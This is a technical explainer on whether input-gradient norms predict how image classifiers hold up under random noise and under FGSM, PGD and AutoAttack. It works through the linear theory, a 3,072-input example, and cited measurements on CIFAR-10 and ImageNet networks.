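# Input-gradient sensitivity as a proxy for the robustness of trained classifiers under random noise, FGSM and PGD

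## Input gradients, random noise and attacks, explained on a linear classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Its input gradient is a vector with one derivative for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which a chosen output of the classifier changes as that pixel value changes. Researchers often use the size of this vector as a proxy for robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when random noise or a deliberate attack slightly alters its inputs. They use this proxy because computing a gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas a careful robustness test can take thousands of passes for every image.

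In a linear classifier, the input gradient exactly determines how much a given perturbation changes the output, so small gradients mean small changes. Real networks are not linear, and for them gradient size is a reliable proxy for robustness in some settings and fails badly in others. This section starts with the linear case because it can be solved by hand and shows which differences between noise and attacks would appear in any classifier and which need further explanation.

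### Logits, loss and the gradients

We write the picture as a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until it labels the training pictures well. A trained classifier is the function we get by then fixing the parameters.

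The classifier computes a score for each class i, the logit zᵢ, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss for a picture whose true class is y is −log p_y, which is close to zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. A standard model is a classifier trained with this loss on clean pictures, without any robustness method.

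Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. An input gradient instead consists of derivatives with respect to the pixel values, with the parameters held fixed. Backpropagation computes both. A classifier has several outputs worth differentiating, so there are several input gradients, and papers on robustness do not always use the same one.

The loss gradient is the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

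∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes i.

The size of the loss gradient depends on how steep the logits are and how confident the classifier is. If p_y is almost 1, every weight in the formula is almost 0, so the loss gradient nearly vanishes however steep the logits are.

The margin does not use softmax. It is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, m = z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, and the prediction is wrong when m is negative. Its input gradient, the margin gradient g, equals ∇z_y − ∇zⱼ, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit. With two classes, the loss gradient and g lie along the same line, because the formula above reduces to ∇L = −(1 − p_y) g. With more classes, the loss gradient includes the logit gradients of every wrong class, so it can lie along a different line.

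Some papers report the norm of the whole Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. This norm is usually the square root of the sum of squared entries. Computing it doesn't require a label, but it takes a backward pass for each class, which is a lot of computation on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset that usually has 1,000 classes. The norm also includes slopes that have no effect on the decision. If all logits rise by the same amount, the Jacobian norm can be large even though the margin does not change.

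A gradient norm reduces any of these vectors to one number. The L1 norm, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the L2 norm, ‖g‖₂, is the Euclidean length. Which one to use depends on the kind of disturbance, and the Taylor expansion below shows why.

### Noise, FGSM and PGD

The classifier receives x + δ, where x is the original picture and δ is the change to it. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ allowed in a stated norm. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel value change by at most ε, so the altered picture stays within a box around the original. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, so the altered picture stays within a ball. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity (eight brightness levels out of 255) and 0.5 in L2.

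Random noise does not depend on the classifier. Gaussian noise draws each δᵢ independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Uniform noise draws each δᵢ independently and uniformly from the interval between −ε and ε, so it stays inside the L-infinity box.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does use the classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as

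x' = x + ε · sign(∇L).

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, using only the signs of the gradient entries and ignoring their sizes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a generous budget of 0.25, it drove a shallow softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a small maxout neural network to 89.4%. Goodfellow and his co-authors, who introduced the attack, also wanted to explain adversarial examples, small alterations that cause a wrong label. They argued that these arise because networks behave too linearly, and offered the success of an attack built on a linear approximation as evidence. The prevailing guess at the time was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame.

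A single step is a crude way to search a box. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method's designers made it "*fast*, rather than optimal", and describe a refinement by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller sign steps and clips the result to the same budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned that idea into the field's standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD:

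xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that has left the box to the nearest value inside it. Implementations also clip the values to the valid range from 0 to 1. PGD differs from FGSM mainly in that it computes a new gradient ∇L(xᵗ) at every intermediate picture, so it can change direction when the slope changes. It usually starts at a random point in the box rather than at the clean picture. It may also restart from several such points, and a picture then counts as broken if any of the runs breaks it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing pictures, uses typical settings, with a uniform random start, 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, and three restarts with the worst result kept.

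Mądry and his co-authors embedded the attack in a min-max problem. The inner problem is to find the δ within the budget that maximises the loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that minimise this worst loss, averaged over the data. Adversarial training puts this into practice by attacking the training pictures during training and training on the results, either instead of or together with the clean pictures.

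### Adversarial accuracy and its cost

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack, and it depends on both the attack and its budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially with a budget of 8/255 and measured 87.3% accuracy on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and budget were the same for all three attacks, so accuracy fell from one to the next only because the search for a harmful δ improved.

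Ideally, we would measure the share of pictures for which no harmful δ exists within the budget. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking this exactly is computationally intractable in general, so an attack can only give an upper bound. High adversarial accuracy may therefore mean either that the classifier is strong or that the attack is weak.

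AutoAttack is meant to make the second explanation less likely. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. Their replacement for PGD halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far. They run it once with cross-entropy and once with a new loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect. The second run targets nine wrong classes in turn. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes, and Square Attack, which tries random square patches for 5,000 queries without using gradients. The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. An image counts as correctly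 classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

That last rule can greatly lower the measured accuracy. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack alone left 89.48% of the pictures correctly classified, and the full set of attacks left none. Across 49 published defences without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the correction was small, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, though a tighter one. AutoAttack remains the usual reference, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, uses it.

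These attacks take a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues calculate that attacking the ImageNet test set once with 1,000 PGD iterations takes as many forward and backward passes as 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, an epoch being one full run through the training pictures. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes per picture for AutoAttack under an L2 budget. People therefore scale down their evaluations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that dropped FAB, kept a quarter of the test pictures and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. By comparison, computing a gradient norm takes only two passes per picture.

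### What one gradient predicts

The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the margin near x by a straight slope:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ,

where g · δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ. The terms left out are of second and higher order in δ. On a linear classifier they are zero and the formula is exact, provided the runner-up class stays the same, as it must when there are only two classes.

To find the worst case under an L-infinity budget, look at the sum one term at a time. Each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The lowest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is therefore −ε|gᵢ|, reached at δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), and adding up these terms gives a worst-case change of

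−ε‖g‖₁.

On a two-class problem, FGSM computes the perturbation that achieves it, because the loss rises in the direction that lowers the margin.

Under an L2 budget the pixel values have to share the budget, and the best way to spend it is to follow the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ cannot fall below −‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points directly against g. The worst-case change is then

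−ε‖g‖₂.

Both results are cases of one rule. If the budget is measured in the Lp norm, the damage depends on the dual norm of the gradient, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) also prove that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

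In principle, then, predicting accuracy under an L-infinity attack requires the L1 norm of the gradient rather than the more familiar Euclidean (L2) norm. In practice, using the L2 norm may do little harm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relation between the average L1 and L2 norms across CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training methods. The slope of that relation changes with input size, though, so the two norms are not interchangeable when the networks take images of different resolutions.

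A gradient norm on its own leaves out how far the margin has to fall. Setting the worst-case change equal to the margin gives the smallest budget that flips the label,

ε* = m / ‖g‖,

with the dual norm in the denominator. This ratio of margin to margin-gradient norm is a distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which the top two logits are equal. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies m and g by ten and leaves the ratio alone, as it should, since no decision has changed. For a linear classifier with more than two classes the exact distance is the smallest such ratio over all the wrong classes, and the winner need not be the runner-up: a class further behind may be catching up faster.

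For every attack budget ε, the predicted adversarial accuracy is the share of pictures with a ratio above ε. Having predictions for every budget is useful because which of two models is more robust can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in an L2 ranking when the budget varied. Their attack starts its search from a first-order estimate of the boundary distance, computed with the dual norm of the gradient, and then corrects the estimate by attacking.

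Noise needs the same expansion and a little probability. Its mean is zero, so the mean of g · δ is zero as well: to first order, zero-mean noise does not change the average margin at all. What it changes is the spread. For Gaussian noise, g · δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. A uniform draw between −ε and ε has variance ε²/3, so for uniform noise the standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂/√3, and the distribution is close to normal if many pixel values contribute. The chance that Gaussian noise flips the label on a two-class linear problem is

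Φ( −m / (σ‖g‖₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Margin and gradient again enter only through their ratio. However large σ becomes, the chance never exceeds one half for a picture that starts on the correct side.

If noise shifts the average margin, the gradient at x cannot explain the shift. For Gaussian noise and a smooth margin function, the leading term of the shift is ½σ² times the sum of the margin's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Reporting only the mean change in the margin therefore measures its curvature and gives no information about its slope.

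Goodfellow and colleagues used the zero-mean argument to explain why training on noisy pictures offers so little protection, and they trained on noise as a control for training on FGSM examples. Their maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training, 90.4% after training with uniform noise of the same budget, and 86.2% after training with random jumps of exactly ±ε. A larger version trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. The noisy pictures came from the same box as the attacks, but almost none of them lay in a harmful direction.

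### An example with 3,072 inputs

Consider a two-class linear classifier whose inputs are the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, d = 3,072. Every entry of the margin gradient has an absolute value of 0.01, and some entries are positive and others negative. The picture has a margin of 0.5, the L-infinity budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314), and no pixel value is close enough to 0 or 1 for clipping to matter.

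The L1 norm of the gradient is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. FGSM lowers the margin by 0.0314 × 30.72, or about 0.96, from 0.5 to −0.46, which flips the label. A budget just above 0.5/30.72, or about 0.0163, would have been enough. That is a little over four brightness levels out of 255.

Uniform noise in the same box barely changes the margin. The L2 norm of the gradient is 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.554, so the standard deviation of the margin is 0.0314 × 0.554/√3, or about 0.010. The attack moves the margin √(3d) times as much as a typical draw of noise, which is exactly 96 times for d = 3,072. To flip the label, the noise would have to move the margin by about fifty standard deviations, which will not happen in any experiment.

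Gaussian noise with the same variance has σ = 0.0181, or 4.6/255, and gives the margin the same mean and standard deviation. Under uniform noise the margin is also nearly normal, because it sums 3,072 small independent contributions. The two distributions differ only in the remote tails, since only Gaussian noise can leave the box. To mislabel this picture in one draw out of a hundred, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 0.39, or nearly 100/255.

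| Disturbance | Change in the margin | In the example | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, ε = 8/255 | mean 0, standard deviation ε‖g‖₂/√3 | standard deviation 0.010 | 0.47 to 0.53 in nearly every draw |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 4.6/255 | mean 0, standard deviation σ‖g‖₂ | standard deviation 0.010 | 0.47 to 0.53 in nearly every draw |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | −ε‖g‖₁ | −0.96 | −0.46 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 | −ε‖g‖₁ | −0.96 | −0.46 |
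| Worst case in L2, ε = 0.5 | −ε‖g‖₂ | −0.28 | 0.22 |

PGD gains nothing over FGSM here. The gradient has the same signs at every step, so every step moves toward the same corner of the box. Starting from the clean picture, each step of 2/255 lowers the margin by 0.24. The third step flips the label, and the fourth reaches the FGSM corner. From a random start, some pixel values begin near the opposite side of the box and need up to eight steps to cross it. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training would stop about 0.015 short of the full shift on average, while their twenty-step attack reaches it. Given enough steps, every restart ends at the same corner. The next step then leaves the box and the projection undoes it, so every later step gives the same picture. Doldo and colleagues use such repetition to make PGD faster. Once a fixed-step attack returns to a point it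 has already visited, it will only repeat the same points, so the program can stop.

The noise is harmless because of its direction, not its size. The uniform noise vector in this example has a typical Euclidean length of about 1.0, and the decision boundary is only 0.5/0.554 = 0.90 away. The noise is therefore long enough to cross the boundary, but it doesn't, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the gradient. Its positive and negative contributions to the classifier's output mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the signs so that all the contributions add up.

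The factor of 96 applies when the gradient's entries are all equal. In general, FGSM moves the margin by √3 · ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ standard deviations of the uniform noise. If the entries look like draws from a normal distribution, the factor falls to about 77. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, it is √3, and noise is nearly as dangerous as the attack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the same dependence on ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ for linear classifiers, up to constants, and extends it to noise from other Lp balls and to correlated Gaussian noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already proved the factor of order √d for uniform noise on linear classifiers.

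The same picture has a margin of 0.5, so softmax gives its true class a probability of 0.62, and each entry of the loss gradient has size 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038. The first-order formula then predicts that FGSM will raise the loss by 0.36. The actual rise is 0.48, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the margin even though the margin is a linear function of the picture. Multiplying both logits by ten changes no decision on any picture and leaves ε* at 0.0163. But it makes the margin gradient ten times larger and the loss gradient more than five times smaller, since the probability of the true class rises to 0.993. The original classifier would therefore rank as more robust by margin-gradient norm and the rescaled one by loss-gradient norm, although the two are equally robust.

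Multiplying the logits by a hundred leaves loss-gradient entries of about 10⁻²², which finite-precision arithmetic can round to zero. Croce and Hein show on a published CIFAR-10 defence that PGD can fail for this reason alone and work again once the logits are scaled back down. This is the simplest form of gradient masking, in which gradients are too small or too erratic to guide an attack even though harmful perturbations exist.

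### Input size

The gap between noise and attack widens with the number of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues first explained why. If a linear unit has n weights with average magnitude w, the worst perturbation in the box changes the unit's output by εwn. The limit ε on each pixel value stays the same as n grows, so imperceptible changes to many pixel values add up to a large change in the output.

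Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate from d to √d, where d is the number of inputs, because the usual way of initialising a network makes each weight smaller in proportion to 1/√d. They proved the √d law for a broad class of networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs without adding information. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient and the vulnerability both still grew in line with √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training flattened the trend. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports greater vulnerability at larger image sizes. On one dataset, the average squared distortion needed for an untargeted attack fell from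 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at image size 64 to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at image size 400.

A raw gradient norm is therefore a poor basis for comparing networks with different input resolutions, because part of the difference in norm comes from the pixel count alone.

### Where curvature enters

For a two-class linear model, the input gradient and the margin determine the error rates under Gaussian and uniform noise and the result of FGSM, which is also the result of PGD. The linear example has a gap of 96 to 1 between noise and attack, so a large gap of this kind does not show that a network is unusual. A gap between FGSM and a well-run PGD, which a two-class linear model never has, means that the network's gradient changes somewhere inside the budget, so the function is curved. ("Curved" here includes the many networks that consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient jumps instead of turning gradually.)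 With more than two classes, however, PGD may improve slightly on FGSM even when every logit is linear, because the cross-entropy gradient weighs the wrong classes differently as their probabilities change.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shows such a gap, with a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy between FGSM and twenty-step PGD. They also observed the cause more directly. As the perturbation budget grew, the harmful perturbations they found aligned less and less with the gradient at the clean image, and some had a negative inner product with it.

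Local linearity is the degree to which the gradient at an input describes the function across the whole perturbation budget, and it depends on the size of the budget as much as on the network. The evidence for the linear approximation is good at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with various kinds and strengths of regularisation, attacked them with PGD, and plotted vulnerability against the average norm of the loss gradient. The points fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. But their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, and the usual 8/255 is about 3.1%, six times as large. The second-order term grows with the square of the perturbation, so it is about forty times as large at 8/255, and the result doesn't establish that the gradient norm is still a good proxy there.

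Curvature may also affect robustness to noise and to attacks differently. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary before it changes a nonlinear classifier's label, provided the boundary is flat enough. This condition is strict. For 3,072 inputs, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so classifiers that violate it may still follow the rule. Fawzi et al. report that their estimates fit the deep networks they tested very accurately.

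Franceschi and colleagues make a milder assumption, that the boundary near a picture fits between two parallel planes with high probability over the noise. They cite two-dimensional slices, taken along random directions, in which the boundaries of deep networks look almost flat. An attack instead searches for the few directions along which the margin falls fastest, and flatness in a typical slice does not limit how sharply the function bends along those directions.

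## Random noise, FGSM and PGD on the same ImageNet networks

On a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, random noise has almost no effect at a budget where FGSM flips the label, and PGD cannot improve on FGSM. Trained ImageNet networks also withstand noise far better than attacks, but FGSM and PGD find different perturbations on them. Rossolini (2026) tested four pretrained networks with noise and attacks in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, using 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Three of the networks are convolutional (ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and VGG-16). The fourth, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention layers.

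### Random search

Rossolini first used a brute-force search, which drew random perturbations of a fixed size for each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly and counted the image as broken if any of them changed the label. The search used up to 700,000 draws per image, enough for about an even chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million draws. It still broke far fewer images than FGSM or PGD at the same perturbation budget, and caught up only at large budgets. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

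We would expect this from the linear theory. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, FGSM moves the margin of a linear classifier by about 536 standard deviations of uniform noise in the same box. The most effective of 700,000 random draws moves it by about five standard deviations. Drawing ten times as many would add less than half a standard deviation, so a random search of any practical length covers about 1% of the distance that FGSM covers in one step.

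### Noise tilted towards an attack

Rossolini then asked how much an attack has to guide the noise before it causes misclassifications. The procedure scales an attack's perturbation δ to Euclidean length one to get a direction v. It then draws a Gaussian vector with standard deviation 1 in every entry, adds κv, and rescales the sum to the norm of δ. With the concentration κ at 0, the direction is purely random, and as κ grows, the result approaches δ. The "directional perturbation risk" is the share of these draws that the network misclassifies, estimated from 256 draws per picture and averaged over pictures.

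Rossolini proposes κ = d^(1/4) as a reference point, which is about 19.7 for ImageNet. This tilt is slight compared with the random part of the vector, which has a length of about 388, so the noise still makes an angle of about 87 degrees with the attack. But an untilted draw is typically within a fifth of a degree of perpendicular, so this "nearby" noise is about twenty times as well aligned with the attack as ordinary noise.

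The table gives results for an L-infinity budget of 4/255. PGD-5 and PGD-20 are PGD with 5 and 20 steps of size 2/255. DN is Rossolini's own attack, described below.

| Network | Attack | Attack success | Misclassified under nearby noise | κ at which noise misclassifies a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 0.929 | 0.094 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-5 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 153 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-20 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 244 |
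| ResNet-50 | DN | 0.990 | 0.106 | 41 |
| ViT-B | FGSM | 0.645 | 0.045 | 114 |
| ViT-B | PGD-5 | 0.962 | 0.017 | 230 |
| ViT-B | PGD-20 | 0.997 | 0.009 | 379 |
| ViT-B | DN | 0.782 | 0.045 | 83 |

On ResNet-50, PGD-20 caused errors on every image and FGSM on 93% of them. Yet noise tilted towards the PGD-20 perturbations caused errors only 1.5% of the time, while noise tilted towards the FGSM perturbations did so six times as often. Converted to angles, the last column shows that noise had to come within about 82 degrees of the FGSM direction, or about 58 degrees of the PGD-20 direction, before a quarter of the draws caused errors.

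The rescaling weakens the L-infinity comparison because it makes the largest entry of the noise equal to the budget, and the largest of 150,528 normal draws is about 4.6 standard deviations out. At 4/255, the noise therefore changes a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level, while FGSM changes every pixel value by four, so the noise is much shorter than the attack in Euclidean length. Under an L2 budget the two lengths are equal, and FGSM still has the higher misclassification rate under nearby noise. At a budget of 1.0 on ResNet-50, that rate was 11.7% for FGSM and 5.3% for PGD-20, although FGSM succeeded on 80.1% of the pictures and PGD-20 on 99.9%. More steps do not always narrow the failure region, since at an L2 budget of 2.0 the rate was 5.4% for PGD-5 and 6.9% for PGD-20.

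### Why the stronger attack finds the narrower region

According to Rossolini, PGD exploits very narrow ranges of direction. The first-order expansion suggests why PGD would do this and FGSM would not.

Tilted noise contains a scaled-down copy of the attack. For FGSM at 4/255 and κ = 19.7, the copy is about 1% of full size, or 1/25 of a brightness level in each pixel value. The rest of the noise is random and causes few errors. Without a tilt, the error rate is the same for every attack at a given budget, and the PGD-20 result suggests it is at most about 1.5%. Most of the errors near the FGSM direction must therefore come from the scaled-down copy.

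The linear approximation is most accurate for steps this small, and to first order no perturbation in the box raises the loss faster than FGSM's. PGD follows new gradients at points further out to reach a high loss at the edge of the budget, so its final perturbation depends on how the function curves along the way. This perturbation raises the loss more than FGSM's at full size, but its initial slope is lower. When both are scaled down to 1% of full size, curvature has little effect, so PGD's perturbation raises the loss less.

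Rossolini did not test this explanation, but the DN attack is consistent with it. At each step DN averages the loss gradient over ten noisy versions of the current picture, so it follows a slope that holds across a neighbourhood of that picture. It had the highest or joint highest nearby-noise rate on all four networks, and like FGSM it failed on some pictures where PGD succeeded. PGN also adds noise at each step but penalises curvature too. Its nearby-noise rate on ResNet-50 was only 6.1%, lower than FGSM's, which Rossolini sees as a reason to doubt that a flatter loss surface goes with a broader failure region.

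FGSM's results give further evidence of curvature. When the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, its success rate fell from 0.929 to 0.909 on ResNet-50, and it also fell on VGG-16 and WideResNet-101. Some images that were misclassified at the smaller budget were therefore classified correctly at the larger one. Apart from the effect of clipping, this could not happen if the logits were linear. FGSM moves along the same ray at both budgets, and with linear logits the margin along that ray would be the minimum of several linear functions, so once it fell below zero it would stay there.

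ViT-B resisted FGSM much better than ResNet-50 and was less sensitive to tilted noise, but PGD-20 still broke 99.7% of its pictures. FGSM success at 4/255 was 0.977 for VGG-16, 0.929 for ResNet-50, 0.871 for WideResNet-101 and 0.645 for ViT-B. The nearby-noise rates put the networks in the same order when the direction came from FGSM or PGD-20. With PGD-5, the last two switched places, at 1.7% for ViT-B and 1.5% for WideResNet-101. PGD-20 success was at least 0.997 for every network, so it could not separate them. FGSM was therefore more useful than PGD-20 for comparing the noise robustness of ordinary networks. However, four networks are a small sample, and the relation may not hold for networks trained on FGSM, which may resist it and still fail under PGD.

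### How much larger random noise must be

The theory behind these gaps is a decade older than the measurements. The √d rule of Fawzi and colleagues implies that the decision boundary is about 388 times as far from an ImageNet image along a random direction as along the shortest path.

They also treat the cases in between, where an attacker may search only within a random subspace of dimension m. The distance to the boundary is then about √(d/m) times what it is for an unrestricted attacker. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long, which can remain invisible. Very little freedom to choose the direction is enough to make noise dangerous, as with Rossolini's slightly tilted noise.

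The boundary of a nonlinear network can be less flat when the subspace is larger. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides, and the radius of curvature is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest point. Their sufficient condition requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance from the picture to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number of dimensions in the subspace. On ImageNet, this factor is more than 750,000 for purely random noise and about 500 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions. The condition applies to the boundary between each relevant pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

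Their experiments tested the √(d/m) rule on random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest harmful perturbation inside a subspace and divided its length by the predicted length. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, and reached 1.10 on a small CIFAR-10 network. The fit is close, but the smallest ImageNet subspace still has about 1,500 dimensions, so the experiments do not test the rule for noise along a single random direction. They also did not measure the curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

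Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to noise drawn from a distribution. They bound how far the noise must be scaled before a fixed small share of draws changes the label. For uniform noise in an L-infinity box, this scale is, up to constants, the size of the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes the label times ‖∇f‖₁/‖∇f‖₂, where f is the difference between the two logits. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ and total variance one, it is the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary times ‖∇f‖₂/‖√Σ ∇f‖₂, a ratio that equals √d when all d pixel values receive independent noise of the same strength. If the boundary is only approximately flat, the bounds widen by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, where γ is the offset of the two planes enclosing the boundary, as a fraction of the image's distance from it.

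For nonlinear networks, ∇f in these formulas is the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary. A backward pass at the clean image computes the gradient at that image, and the two gradients agree only if f is close to linear between the two points. The theorem therefore supports the link between boundary distance and robustness to random noise, but it doesn't show that the gradient at the clean image measures either.

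To test the uniform case, Franceschi and colleagues chose one constant, 0.72, on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They then used the same constant to predict the noise level at which 1.5% of draws would change VGG-19's label on 200 ImageNet pictures, and the prediction was accurate for every norm they tried. For an L-infinity box, the prediction implies that VGG-19 can tolerate uniform noise about 160 times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation. The theory also gave a good approximation for rounding pixel values to a few levels, which adds an error that resembles uniform noise. Most of the 8,000 pictures tested kept their label with only three bits per value.

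The Gaussian test added noise only to nearly white pixels. The theory predicted a ratio of noise size to boundary distance between √d/2 and 2√d, and the results across 30,000 pictures roughly agreed. The ratio exceeded the upper limit for pictures with large white areas. Franceschi and colleagues suspect that white backgrounds are common enough for the network's boundaries to correlate with them, so the noise would no longer have a random direction relative to the gradient.

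### Predicting accuracy under noise from the gradient

Monte Carlo sampling measures noise robustness directly but slowly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification*, replace it with the linear formula. For two classes, the probability that a correctly classified picture keeps its label under Gaussian noise is approximately

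Φ( m / (σ‖g‖₂) ),

with m the margin and g the margin gradient at the clean picture. Averaging this over the correctly classified pictures and multiplying by clean accuracy gives a predicted accuracy under noise, apart from the few wrong labels that noise happens to correct.

With more than two classes, noise can change the prediction to any wrong class, not only the runner-up. Let mᵢ be the logit of the true class minus that of wrong class i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of mᵢ. Each wrong class has a ratio mᵢ/(σ‖gᵢ‖₂). The estimate is the probability that C − 1 standard normal variables, one for each wrong class, are all below their ratios. The correlation between two of these variables is the cosine of the angle between the corresponding gradients.

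These correlations can greatly change the error rate. For an ImageNet image with a ratio of 3 for all 999 wrong classes, the error rate is 0.13% if all the gradients point the same way, because the noise crosses either every boundary or none. It rises to 74% if the gradients are perpendicular to one another, because the chances of crossing each boundary accumulate. Han and colleagues found strongly correlated gradients in practice. The exact formula has no closed form, so they also tested a simpler approximation that ignores the correlations, and it stayed close to the full calculation on CIFAR-10.

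Neither form requires Gaussian noise. For uniform noise, σ = ε/√3, and Han and colleagues extend the result to other independent noise, provided that no small group of pixel values dominates.

The estimate's error comes from curvature. For quadratic decision functions, Han and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the noise level and with the ratio of the largest curvature to the slope. They compared the estimate with 10,000 random draws per image on the full test sets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For linear models, the estimate was accurate at every noise level. For networks, the error was small at low noise levels and grew with the noise. It stayed small over a wider range of noise levels for ResNet-18 networks trained with a penalty on the gradient norm, which Han and colleagues attribute to greater local linearity.

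A second version of the estimator averages the margins and their gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, so the linear approximation fits the region where the noise falls. It was slightly more accurate than the version based on the clean gradient. Both were much faster than sampling, which took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor for 50 CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 0.1. The clean-gradient estimate took two seconds, and the averaged estimate took six seconds with five copies per picture. None of these tests used ImageNet, where a thousand classes make the full formula take more compute and the dimension is about fifty times as high.

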